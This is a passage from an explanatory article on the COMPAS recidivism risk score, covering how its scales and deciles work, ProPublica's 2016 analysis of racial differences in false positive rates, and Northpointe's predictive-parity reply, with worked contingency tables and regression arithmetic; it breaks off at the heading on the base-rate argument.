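# The COMPAS recidivism score: the dispute over its fairness and what public pressure changed

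## What COMPAS is and how its scores are made and used

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is commercial software that scores how likely a person in the US criminal justice system is to offend again. Jails, courts, prisons and probation offices use the scores alongside the judgment of their staff. Studies of COMPAS measure reoffending, or recidivism, as a new arrest or charge within a set period, usually two years.

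In May 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS scores were biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, answered that the scores were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. Understanding the dispute requires knowing how the software calculates a score and how researchers count its mistakes.

### From supervision planning to sentencing

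The psychometrician Tim Brennan and the corrections professional Dave Wells developed COMPAS. *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?* (Karp, 2023) dates their work to the mid-1990s, while Northpointe's user manual, the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), gives 1998. Northpointe took the trade name equivant in January 2017.

Northpointe built COMPAS for people who supervise offenders. An assessment helps a probation officer with a new case decide how closely to watch the person and which programmes to send them to. It therefore measures both the risk of a new offence and what criminologists call criminogenic needs, which are problems such as drug use, joblessness or criminal friends that research links to crime and that a programme might change. Much of the manual is advice on case plans. For someone who scores high on criminal associates, for example, Northpointe suggests listing the friends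 and relatives they tend to get into trouble with and making a plan to avoid them.

The 2012 version of COMPAS has 41 scales, 16 of them for women only, and each agency chooses which ones to run. Pretrial staff might use only the scale for failure to appear in court. A probation office might run the two recidivism scales on everyone and give the full assessment only to people with moderate or high scores. COMPAS could therefore be used at almost any stage of a criminal case, and agencies used it at most of them. Karp gives examples of pretrial use in Florida and New York, parole planning in California, the assignment of inmates to programmes in Massachusetts, and sentencing in Wisconsin, California and Michigan.

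In 2011 the national conferences of state chief judges and court administrators endorsed principles for using risk and need assessments in sentencing, a very different use from case planning. *Connecting the Dots* (Brennan and Ilarraza, 2015), a Northpointe white paper on supporting sentencing decisions, opens with that endorsement. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) is for officers who put COMPAS results into the presentence report, the background file that a judge reads before passing sentence. It defines evidence-based sentencing as the use of research to assess an offender's risk and needs and to recommend programmes that reduce the risk. This resembles treatment planning, but the judge who reads the report can also send the person to prison.

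Officials in Broward County, Florida, the county whose records ProPublica used, made pretrial release decisions with a score meant for parole, according to *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020).

### The questionnaire, and the few answers that count toward risk

A COMPAS assessment begins with a questionnaire, and the software turns the answers into scores. Most defendants in Broward County answer the questionnaire when they are booked into jail, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A Wisconsin version from 2011 has 137 check-box questions in fifteen categories. Some answers, such as the age at first arrest, come from official records, and others come from an interview or from the person's own report.

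Northpointe's *Measurement & Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) prints many of the questions. They cover how many of the person's friends have been to jail, whether there are gangs in the neighbourhood, and how often the person has moved in the past year. The person also agrees or disagrees with statements about temper, boredom and putting oneself first. For one item, the interviewer judges whether the person is a suspected gang member.

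Most of this information is not used in the risk scores. The software groups the questions into subscales, each producing one number for one theme, and the two recidivism scales use only a handful of these subscales. The general recidivism scale predicts any new offence; Northpointe developed it using new misdemeanours and felonies within two years of the assessment as the outcome. The violent recidivism scale predicts a new offence against a person. The table lists the inputs to both scales, with question counts from *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), which took them from the company's documents.

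| Input | What it covers | Questions | Scale it feeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | Arrests, and past sentences to jail, prison and probation | 4 | General |
| Substance abuse | Drug and alcohol problems | 10 | General |
| Vocation/education | Schooling, work and job skills | 12 | Both |
| History of noncompliance | Failures and new arrests while on probation or parole | 5 | Violent |
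| History of violence | Violent offences, weapons, injuries to victims | 9 | Violent |
| Current age and age at first arrest | | | Violent; also general, on Rudin and colleagues' reading |

The COMPAS risk scores use only some of the questions on the questionnaire, which has caused much confusion. In January 2018, an article in the journal *Science Advances* described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. The company objected in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, which put the number at "six inputs only" and classed the vast majority of the 137 as needs factors, but did not list the six. Other sources give larger counts, which are compatible with equivant's if a whole subscale counts as one input. Rudin and colleagues put the violent scale at up to 26 of the 137 questions, while Northpointe's 2012 manual has 28 items for the violent scale and 25 for the general one.

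The company's descriptions of the scales differ somewhat. In its 2009 document, Northpointe describes the general scale as made up mainly of criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency. The list of components directly below has criminal involvement, vocation/education and drug problems, which leaves out criminal associates and adds schooling and work. For the violent scale, the same document mentions a current assault charge and criminal peers. In the 2012 manual, however, Northpointe explained that it leaves out the current offence because it had not found it useful for predicting later violence. Karp, using the 2019 edition of the manual, found no attitudes or associations among the factors named for either scale, but complained that the wording was too vague to be certain.

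Neither scale uses race as an input, but the scores can still be related to race because both scales use work and schooling, which differ on average between racial groups in the United States. Rudin and colleagues also point to questions that look like direct stand-ins for social class, such as one about how hard it is for the person to find a job that pays more than minimum wage.

### The formula for the violent scale

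For the violent scale Northpointe published the form of the calculation but none of its numbers. It is a weighted sum:

Violent score = − w₁ × (current age) − w₂ × (age at first arrest) + w₃ × (history of violence) + w₄ × (vocation/education problems) + w₅ × (history of noncompliance)

Each w is a weight that Northpointe set by how strongly the factor was associated with new offences against persons in its own study data. The manual prints a plain w in all five places, but the subscripts here allow the weights to differ. Both ages carry a minus sign, so a person who is older, or who was older at the first arrest, gets a lower score.

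Age strongly affects the violent recidivism score. The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* gives the example of a 51-year-old man whose five earlier arrests, for assault, domestic violence, a violent property offence and a weapons offence, put him in the top tenth for history of violence. He was first arrested at 33 and has never broken the terms of his supervision. His score is 3 out of 10, which counts as low. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, it would be 8, which counts as high. A young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision can score medium or high without any arrest for violence. Northpointe compares this to car insurance, where a young man may pay a high premium before he has had any accident.

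Northpointe treats the weights it gives the factors in a COMPAS score as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted in *State v. Loomis* (2016), a challenge to the use of COMPAS at sentencing, that the company does not disclose them. The company's researchers have since pointed out that every client agency can see the variables and the scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues replied that the person being scored cannot see this information.

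The printed formula may also differ from the one COMPAS uses. Rudin and colleagues tested it on the Broward records. For people whose current arrest is their first, age and age at first arrest are equal. Some of them should also have the lowest possible value on every subscale, so nobody of the same age can score lower. If the formula holds, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, but in the data they lie on a curve. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, writing for the company, answered that the manual gives an informal description for practitioners, and that a discussion of how variables are transformed did not belong in it. Rudin and colleagues replied, "It is an equation!" They had also looked for a separate effect of age at first arrest and could not isolate one, though they lacked much of the questionnaire data. The formula is probably a fair guide to what goes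 into the violent score, but a poor guide to how much a year of age changes the score at 20 compared with 50.

### From raw score to Low, Medium or High

The weighted sum gives a raw score, which can be negative and means little on its own. The software therefore compares it with the scores of a reference group, which Northpointe calls a norm group. Northpointe ranked the group's members by raw score and divided them into ten parts of about equal size, numbered from 1 for the lowest scores to 10 for the highest. A person's decile score is the number of the part their raw score falls into. Deciles 1 to 4 are labeled Low, 5 to 7 Medium and 8 to 10 High.

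The manual gives the cut-offs for a composite group of 7,381 people from prisons, parole, jails and probation:

| Level | Deciles | General raw score | Violent raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1–4 | −0.40 or less | −2.00 or less |
| Medium | 5–7 | above −0.40, up to 0.20 | above −2.00, up to −1.20 |
| High | 8–10 | above 0.20 | above −1.20 |

A general raw score of 0.10 falls in decile 7, which counts as Medium, and a score of 0.30 falls in decile 8, which counts as High. The deciles cover unequal ranges of raw scores. General raw scores in the group run from −2.84 to 1.87. The lowest decile covers about a third of that range, while the whole Medium band, which holds three tenths of the people, covers only about an eighth. Because scores are crowded in the middle, a small difference in the answers there can move a person by a decile or two.

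A decile shows where a person ranks within a reference group. About 60% of the group ranks above someone with a 4 and 30% below, but the decile does not show what share of people with a 4 are later arrested again. Northpointe warns in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* that a low decile need not mean a low risk of violence if the reference group consists of very violent people. The agency chooses the group from the eight in the manual: prison and parole, jail, probation, and a composite, each for men and for women. The formula does not include sex, but by default the software ranks women against women and men against men, so the same raw score can give a woman and a man different deciles.

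Wisconsin's corrections department had to choose a norm group after gathering its own data. In a draft paper, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, it compared 17,593 assessments from community supervision and 3,546 from its prisons, all from 2012 and 2013, with Northpointe's composite group to decide which to use from then on. Changing the norm group can change people's deciles even when nothing about them or the formula has changed.

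Each agency also decides how to act on a given decile, so a 6 might bring strict supervision in one county and routine supervision in the next. In 2009 Northpointe advised local officials to find their own "comfort levels" for each risk scale, and said that rural communities generally tolerate less risk than cities do.

The official sees the results as a bar chart. In a sample report from Northpointe, four bars at the top show risk (violence, recidivism, failure to appear, and noncompliance in the community), and a longer profile below shows criminal history and needs. Both parts come under the single heading "Risk Assessment". Karp argues that this layout encourages readers to treat the need scales as predictors of crime, which the company says they are not. Karp quotes Wisconsin briefs and sentencing transcripts in which lawyers and judges read them that way.

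In its manual, Northpointe describes risk assessment as a way to identify groups with higher rates of reoffending, not as a verdict on an individual. It tells agencies to expect staff to disagree with about one in ten computed scores, override them and record why. Accuracy can also vary between groups. DCJS, New York State's criminal justice agency, found that the general scale substantially overestimated rearrest in certain vehicle and traffic law cases and somewhat underestimated it in certain penal law cases.

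### How to count the mistakes

Nearly everything in the dispute depends on four percentages. ProPublica combined Medium and High into one category, "higher risk", which means a decile score of 5 or more. Northpointe calls the same category "Not Low". As an example with invented numbers, suppose an agency scores 200 people, waits two years and then checks the arrest records.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
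|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Low risk | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The *base rate* is the share of the whole group with a new arrest, whatever their scores: 80 of 200, or 40%.

The *false positive rate* is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had rated higher risk. Here that is 40 of 120, or 33%. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had rated low risk, which is 20 of 80, or 25%.

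The *positive predictive value* is the share of people with a higher-risk rating who had a new arrest. Of the 100 people with that rating, 60 had a new arrest, so the value is 60%.

The same 40 people, who were rated higher risk but not arrested again, appear in two of these figures. They make up 33% of everyone without a new arrest and 40% of everyone rated higher risk. The second figure is 100% minus the predictive value. A defendant who was not arrested again will probably care about the first figure, but a judge looking at a score can only use the second, because the judge cannot know whether the defendant will be arrested in the next two years.

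All of these except the base rate also depend on the cutoff for higher risk. If only deciles 8 to 10 counted as higher risk, fewer people would get that label. The false positive rate would then fall or stay the same, and the false negative rate would rise or stay the same, even though the scores had not changed.

Researchers often measure how well scores predict new arrests with the AUC, or area under the curve, which does not depend on a cutoff score. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Northpointe's 2012 manual lists outcome studies from Michigan, New York and California with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.74. The company calls values from 0.70 to 0.75 moderate to strong.

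### The dispute in outline

- **May 2016.** ProPublica publishes *Machine Bias* together with an article on its methods. The reporters had obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 and checked who faced new charges within two years, the same period that the tool's makers had used.
- **July 2016.** Three Northpointe researchers, Dieterich, Mendoza and the tool's co-developer Brennan, publish a report in reply. ProPublica responds to it the same month.
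- **September 2016.** The journal *Federal Probation* carries a rejoinder to ProPublica by Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. Its three authors worked at a California university, a criminal justice institute and the administrative office of the federal courts.

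## ProPublica's case: Black defendants who were not rearrested were more often rated higher risk

In 2014 Eric Holder, then US attorney general, warned that risk scores might be bringing bias into the courts and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so ProPublica carried out its own study. Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed 19 American risk tools with Jay Singh, told the reporters she could find no substantial set of US studies on racial bias in the scores. In Broward County, researchers at Florida State University had concluded in 2010 that COMPAS predicted equally well for defendants of different races, but they had not checked whether it sorted the races differently into low and high risk.

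ProPublica's reporters found that COMPAS's errors differed by race. Among defendants who were not rearrested within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk.

### Matching scores to later arrests

ProPublica chose Broward because it is a large county that uses COMPAS for pretrial release, and because Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office had adopted the scores in 2008, hoping to release enough low-risk people to avoid needing another jail. It gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014 in response to a public records request. The reporters dropped assessments made for parole, probation and other purposes, which left 11,757 people scored before trial.

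To find out what those people did next, the reporters downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, dated up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. They added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the state, and took each person's race from the sheriff's files. Mistyped names or birth dates can cause matching errors, and in a random sample of 400 cases the reporters found an error rate of 3.75%, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points.

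ProPublica's reporters also needed a rule for what counts as recidivism. Northpointe's 2009 validation study had counted fingerprintable arrests that led to a charge and a court filing. ProPublica interpreted this as a criminal offence that led to a jail booking and came after the offence for which the person was scored. To identify that earlier offence, the reporters looked for an arrest or charge within 30 days of the assessment and removed cases where they found none. They excluded traffic tickets, some breaches of local ordinances, arrests for missing a court date and new charges for old crimes. For violent recidivism, they used the FBI's list: murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault.

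ProPublica followed the company's definitions where it could, so its results were hard to dismiss as the product of an unfavorable measure. The number of people varies between analyses because each needs different information. The main counts cover 7,214 people with two full years of records.

### The counts for each race

ProPublica published these counts for the general recidivism scale.

**Black defendants**

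| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 1,369 | 805 | 2,174 |
| Low risk | 532 | 990 | 1,522 |
| Total | 1,901 | 1,795 | 3,696 |

**White defendants**

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 505 | 349 | 854 |
| Low risk | 461 | 1,139 | 1,600 |
| Total | 966 | 1,488 | 2,454 |

All the rates in dispute follow from these sixteen or so numbers:

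| Rate | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.9% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |
| Mistakes of both kinds | 1,337 of 3,696 = 36.2% | 810 of 2,454 = 33.0% |

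ProPublica's case rests on the first two rows. The third row, which ProPublica also published, favours the tool because a higher-risk rating was followed by a new arrest about equally often for both races, and slightly more often for Black defendants. Across all defendants, 61% of those rated higher risk were rearrested. The article describes this figure as how often the tool "correctly predicts recidivism", which could be misread as its overall accuracy. COMPAS classified 65% of all 7,214 people correctly, counting the low-risk ratings as well.

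In its July 2016 reply to the company, ProPublica misstated its own figures, writing that 45% of Black higher-risk defendants were misclassified, against 23% of white ones. Those percentages are the shares of defendants with no new arrest who had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the gap is small and runs the other way. ProPublica's accusation depends entirely on taking the 805 Black and 349 white defendants who were rated higher risk but not rearrested, and dividing each number by everyone in that group who was not rearrested.

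With that denominator, the gap remains when the cutoff or the sample changes. Northpointe objected that combining Medium and High scores inflates the false positive rate, but ProPublica had already tried counting only High scores. The rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, which raised the ratio between them from about two to about three. Responsibly's *Fairness Analysis of COMPAS by ProPublica*, a worked example for a fairness-testing software library, uses a narrower sample of 6,172 people and finds false positive rates of 42.3% for Black defendants and 22.0% for white defendants.

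The number of people at each decile in the same worked example shows where the gap comes from. About 29% of the white defendants are in the lowest decile, compared with 11% of the Black defendants, who are spread fairly evenly up to decile 9. Whatever cutoff an agency chooses, a larger share of Black defendants will score above it.

ProPublica's July reply also argued that COMPAS overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. The software put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk group, though only 51% had a new arrest, and 35% of white defendants, though 39% did. This argument is weaker because the result depends on the cutoff. If only deciles 8 to 10 count as higher risk, the group includes about 27% of Black defendants and 11% of white defendants, far below the rearrest rates of both.

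ProPublica also calculated likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly a higher-risk rating points to a new arrest. The ratio is the share of people with a new arrest who had been rated higher risk, divided by the share of people without one who had been rated higher risk. It is 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. The odds of a new arrest are 0.65 for white defendants overall and 1.45 for those rated higher risk. For Black defendants, they are 1.06 and 1.70. The rating is therefore weaker evidence about a Black defendant, which supports ProPublica's case. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also infers that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. The counts contradict this, since 59% of white defendants rated higher risk had a new arrest, compared with 63% of Black defendants rated higher risk.

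ProPublica borrowed its method from a small 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who examined a rival tool, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, on 532 men in a work-release programme. Whiteacre found that the tool wrongly classed 42.7% of the African American men as high risk, compared with 27.7% of the white men. Bratko (2025) reported the same racial pattern of errors on the COMPAS data across a range of prediction methods, all with an accuracy of about 66% to 67%. If other tools and methods produce the same pattern, the cause is unlikely to be specific to Northpointe's formula.

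### Where "45 percent more likely" comes from

These counts do not adjust for age or criminal record, so Black defendants may simply have had more of whatever raises a score. To test this, ProPublica ran a logistic regression, which estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of a yes-or-no result while the others stay fixed. The result here was whether a person got a higher-risk score. The factors were race, sex, age in three bands, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person was arrested again within two years. Although any new arrest came after the score, the reporters included it so that they could compare people with the same outcome.

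The coefficient for Black defendants, compared with white ones, was 0.477. Coefficients in this kind of model are logarithms of odds ratios, so getting from 0.477 to a statement about likelihood takes some arithmetic:

- The odds ratio is e^0.477, or about 1.61. With everything else in the model equal, a Black defendant's odds of a higher-risk score were 1.61 times a white defendant's.
- The model's constant, −1.526, describes its reference person: a white man aged 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offences and no new arrest. His odds of a higher-risk score are e^−1.526, or 0.217, which is a probability of 17.9%.
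- For a Black man who matches him on the other factors, the odds are 0.217 × 1.61 = 0.350, which is a probability of 25.9%.
- Dividing 25.9% by 17.9% gives 1.45, or "45 percent more likely".

D-Lab's *Bias in the Data (Risk of Recidivism Analysis)*, a re-run of the calculation from Berkeley, does the last steps in a single formula, where p₀ is the reference person's probability:

Risk ratio = odds ratio ÷ (1 − p₀ + p₀ × odds ratio)

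It gives the same 1.45. Its confidence interval for the coefficient runs from 0.341 to 0.613, which at the same baseline means Black defendants were between 31% and 60% more likely to be rated higher risk, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

ProPublica's article states the 45% as if it held for Black defendants in general, but it was calculated for that one reference man. For a white man under 25 with three prior offences who is otherwise the same, the model's predicted probability of a higher-risk score is 64%. For a matching Black man it is 74%, which is only 16% more likely. The odds ratio is 1.61 in both comparisons.

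Each prior offence added 0.269 to the log-odds of a higher-risk score. Being Black was associated with about the same increase as 1.8 extra prior offences. Being under 25 added 1.308, far more than race did. Women were 19% more likely than men to get a higher-risk score after adjusting for the other factors.

The race coefficient is harder to interpret. ProPublica wrote that its test "isolated the effect of race", but race is not an input to COMPAS. The formula uses schooling, work and drug problems, which the regression leaves out, and the regression includes age only in three wide bands. So the coefficient of 0.477 must reflect things that differ on average between Black and white defendants of the same age band and record. Northpointe rejected the model as misspecified. ProPublica answered that it had never tried to predict who would reoffend, only to find out whether race went with a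 higher score after adjusting for other factors. It did, but readers who think unemployment is a fair reason to rate someone riskier will see less bias in the coefficient than those who think it is a proxy for race.

### The violent recidivism scale

According to the article, only 20% of the people predicted to commit violent crimes did so. The rates are based on data from 6,454 people.

| Rate, violent scale | Black defendants | White defendants |
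|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 1,043 of 2,735 = 38.1% | 380 of 2,059 = 18.5% |
| False negative rate | 170 of 443 = 38.4% | 129 of 206 = 62.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 273 of 1,316 = 20.7% | 77 of 457 = 16.8% |
| Base rate | 443 of 3,178 = 13.9% | 206 of 2,265 = 9.1% |

The pattern by race is the same as on the general scale. The false positive rate is twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and the predictive value is slightly higher.

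The 20% figure covers everyone with a decile score of 5 or more. Describing them all as "predicted to commit violent crimes" is strong, since Northpointe never said that a person with a 5 would probably be violent. Only 11.4% of the whole sample had a new arrest for violence, so people rated higher risk were nearly twice as likely as the average defendant to have one. When few people do something, most flags for it will be wrong unless the test is very good at distinguishing those who will from those who won't. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) states the general rule that the odds that a flag is right equal the odds in the whole group multiplied by the likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 11.4%, the ratio must reach about 7.8 for a flag to be right half the time, but it is 1.89 on ProPublica's counts.

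Pollanen, counting only High scores in a different subset of the Broward data with a base rate of 17.3%, finds a likelihood ratio of 4.3 and a predictive value of 47%. At ProPublica's lower base rate, the same ratio would give a predictive value of about 36%. The 20% figure therefore results partly from the low cutoff, though even the High label was wrong more often than right. The racial gap remains at the higher cutoff, where Pollanen's false positive rates are 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants.

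ProPublica ran the regression again for the violent scale, on 4,020 people, and got a coefficient of 0.659 for Black defendants. By the same arithmetic, the reference man's chance of a higher-risk score rises from 9.6% to 17.0% if he is Black, which is where the article gets "77 percent more likely". Age has a much bigger effect than race on this scale. If we change the reference man's age to under 25 instead of changing his race, his chance rises to 71%.

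### How soon people were arrested again

The contingency tables count an arrest after a week the same as one after 23 months, and they leave out anyone with less than two years of records. A Cox proportional hazards model avoids both problems by comparing the rates at which groups are rearrested over time, using each person's record for as long as it lasts. ProPublica fitted one to 10,314 people, following each from the day of the assessment to the first new offence or 1 April 2016, and excluding time in jail or prison.

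The results were moderately good for COMPAS. People with High scores reoffended at 3.5 times the rate of people with Low scores, compared with 5.6 times in Northpointe's own study. ProPublica granted that the 3.5 figure shows predictive value. The model's concordance, a measure related to the AUC that accounts for time, was 63.6% with the three risk levels and 66.4% with the ten deciles. Northpointe's study had reported 68% and cited 70% as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy. Concordance was almost identical for white defendants (62.5%) and Black defendants (62.3%).

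COMPAS ranked people equally well within each race. The reporters then tested whether moving from a Low to a High score meant the same increase in risk for both races by adding interaction terms, which let the effect of the score differ by race. High-scoring white defendants reoffended at 3.61 times the rate of low-scoring white defendants, and the ratio for Black defendants was 2.99. For Medium scores, the ratios were 2.32 for white defendants and 1.95 for Black defendants. The two interaction terms had p-values of 0.0574 and 0.0578, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. ProPublica called the first "almost statistically significant" and still concluded that the score performs differently among racial groups. It found no significant difference on the violent scale.

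Even taken at face value, this result fits poorly with a charge of bias against Black defendants. Based on the coefficients, low-scoring Black defendants had a rate of new offences about 32% higher than low-scoring white defendants. Among people with High scores, the difference was only about 9%. The ratio between high and low scorers is smaller for Black defendants because low-scoring Black defendants reoffended more than their scores suggested. A tool biased against them in what its scores mean would instead overstate their risk. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) reanalyses the Broward data with a related method and also finds the difference among people rated low risk, where it becomes statistically detectable after about nine months. The paper suggests unequal access to housing, jobs and support as a possible cause.

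ProPublica did find that a High score clearly meant a lower risk for women than for men. Of the women rated High, 47.5% reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe sells a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### The standpoint of the person wrongly flagged

Because the predictive values are so close, ProPublica had to justify giving more weight to the false positive rates. It argued in July 2016 that the score looks different to a defendant who is wrongly rated higher risk than it does to a judge. A judge sees a rating that is right about 60% of the time for either race. But a Black defendant who will not be rearrested has a 45% chance of getting the higher-risk label, compared with 23% for a white defendant. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a score could be unbiased for the sentencer, while "from the perspective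 of a criminal defendant it could be biased". Danielle Citron, a law professor, tied this to the purpose of due process, which is to keep the state from falsely accusing people.

The day after publication, Julia Angwin, one of the reporters, said in a radio interview, KLCC's *The Hidden Discrimination In Criminal Risk-Assessment Scores* (2016), that the algorithm was "OK" at predicting new crimes in general. Angwin sympathized with the wish to make courts more objective, but doubted that the scores were making the system fairer if Black defendants were wrongly called high risk twice as often, since that mistake can do a person great damage.

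The computer scientist Nathan Srebro made a related argument in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*. He argued that any tool this uncertain will make many mistakes, and that unless the error rates are equal, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty". The same article compares risk scores to mammograms, which doctors judge partly by how many healthy women get needless biopsies. The law review article *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* makes a more philosophical case for the position, arguing that equal predictive accuracy bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness is usually about what the judge does.

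This argument assumes that a high-risk label harms the defendant. ProPublica's best evidence of such harm is the case of Paul Zilly, who stole a push lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecution and defence had agreed on a plea deal that recommended a year in county jail. Judge James Babler saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Babler later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have imposed that originally without COMPAS. The case suggests that a score can add six months to a sentence, although it has no bearing on race.

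The article relies on pairs of defendants to make its point about race. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, and a friend picked up a child's bicycle and a scooter, worth $80 in total, in a Fort Lauderdale suburb. They tried to ride them and dropped them when a woman shouted. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old, shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools. He had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, while Borden had only juvenile misdemeanours. COMPAS gave Borden an 8 and Prater a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse and stealing electronics.

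The pair illustrates a false positive and a false negative, and shows that a score can defy common sense about whose record is worse. It cannot show that race made the difference, because Borden was 23 years younger and youth raises a COMPAS score a great deal. It also cannot show how common such mistakes are. The reporters' own tables include 349 white defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk and who were not rearrested, and 532 Black defendants whom it rated low risk and who were, so they could have found many pairs with the races reversed.

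It is also unclear how Borden's score of 8 affected her case. Judge John Hurley raised each girl's bond from the recommended $0 to $1,000, and they spent two nights in jail. Hurley told the reporters that he did not remember the case, could not say whether the scores had influenced him, and had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years.

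## Northpointe's case: a given score means the same for Black and white defendants

In July 2016, Northpointe researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan published a 37-page reply to ProPublica, *COMPAS Risk Scales: Demonstrating Accuracy Equity and Predictive Parity*. They reanalysed ProPublica's data and concluded that officials could rely on a higher-risk rating about equally whether the defendant was Black or white.

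All three worked for the company that sold COMPAS, and Brennan had helped develop it. Hamilton (2019), a legal scholar who studied the exchange in *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, observes that they did not hide their affiliation but never acknowledged the conflict of interest. Readers can at least check their numbers, because ProPublica published the data.

### Model errors and target population errors

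Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan distinguished two kinds of error. What they called *model errors* are the false positive and false negative rates on which ProPublica based its case. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk, and the false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom it had rated low. What they called *target population errors* are calculated within each rating group. They are the share of people rated higher risk who had no new arrest, and the share of people rated low who did.

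A judge with a Black defendant who scored 6 can use the fact that 37% of Black defendants with a higher-risk rating had no new arrest. The false positive rate of 45% does not help the judge, because it describes only people already known to have had no new arrest. Northpointe's researchers therefore called model errors, such as this rate, "of no practical use to a practitioner in a criminal justice agency".

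They then gave the rates they thought ProPublica should have used. The table shows these rates for the general scale. The figures for the violent scale can be calculated from the counts in ProPublica's methods article.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| **General scale** | | |
| Rated higher risk, no new arrest | 37% | 41% |
| Rated low, new arrest | 35% | 29% |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
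| **Violent scale** | | |
| Rated higher risk, no new violent arrest | 79% | 83% |
| Rated low, new violent arrest | 9% | 7% |
| Base rate | 14% | 9% |

ProPublica had published the counts behind these figures in May, so Northpointe was disputing the choice of test, not the arithmetic. It argued for *predictive parity*, which requires a tool's predictive values to be about equal across groups, and its researchers concluded that COMPAS met this test.

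Calling these error rates "about equal" is a judgment, though. A higher-risk rating was wrong slightly less often for Black defendants than for white defendants (37% against 41%), and a low rating was wrong more often (35% against 29%). Both differences mean that Black defendants were arrested again somewhat more often than white defendants with the same rating. Hamilton tested these general-scale differences and found both statistically significant, so on a strict reading COMPAS fails the company's own test. Based on the counts in the table, the first difference is right at the usual threshold for significance (p is about 0.05) and the second is well past it. Hamilton describes the second as a disparate impact on Black defendants, which is odd because a low rating that is too generous works in the defendant's favour. The differences are real, but they run in the opposite direction to the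 bias ProPublica alleged.

The company's claim that model errors have no practical use is harder to defend. Hamilton found neither the term "model error" nor "target population error" in Northpointe's earlier public documents. The company's 2017 user manual then used model errors in its own favor, citing similar false positive and false negative rates across groups in a California county as "evidence of model error fairness".

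The argument is sound for an official reading one score, but a county deciding whether to adopt COMPAS needs to know how many Black defendants and how many white defendants who would not reoffend will be labeled higher risk. The false positive rate for each group measures this.

### Accuracy equity

The company's second test was the AUC, which measures how well the scores rank people. Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan calculated it separately for each race on the general scale and got 0.692 and 0.693. They called this similarity *accuracy equity*. ProPublica had found a similar result with its own measure of ranking, so the two sides never disagreed about it.

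The AUC cannot detect the kind of bias that ProPublica alleged, because it compares defendants only with others of the same race. If the software added a fixed amount to every Black defendant's raw score, their order would stay the same, and so would their AUC, even though every one of them would look riskier than before. Equal AUCs do rule out a tool that predicts well for one race and no better than chance for the other. The predictive values are better evidence of whether a 7 means the same for both.

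Hamilton adds that the AUC is built from model errors. It summarizes, across every possible cutoff, the false positive rate and the share of rearrested people whom the tool flagged. Northpointe therefore used those rates to show that COMPAS was accurate, while telling ProPublica that they were the wrong rates for judging bias.

### The base-rate argument

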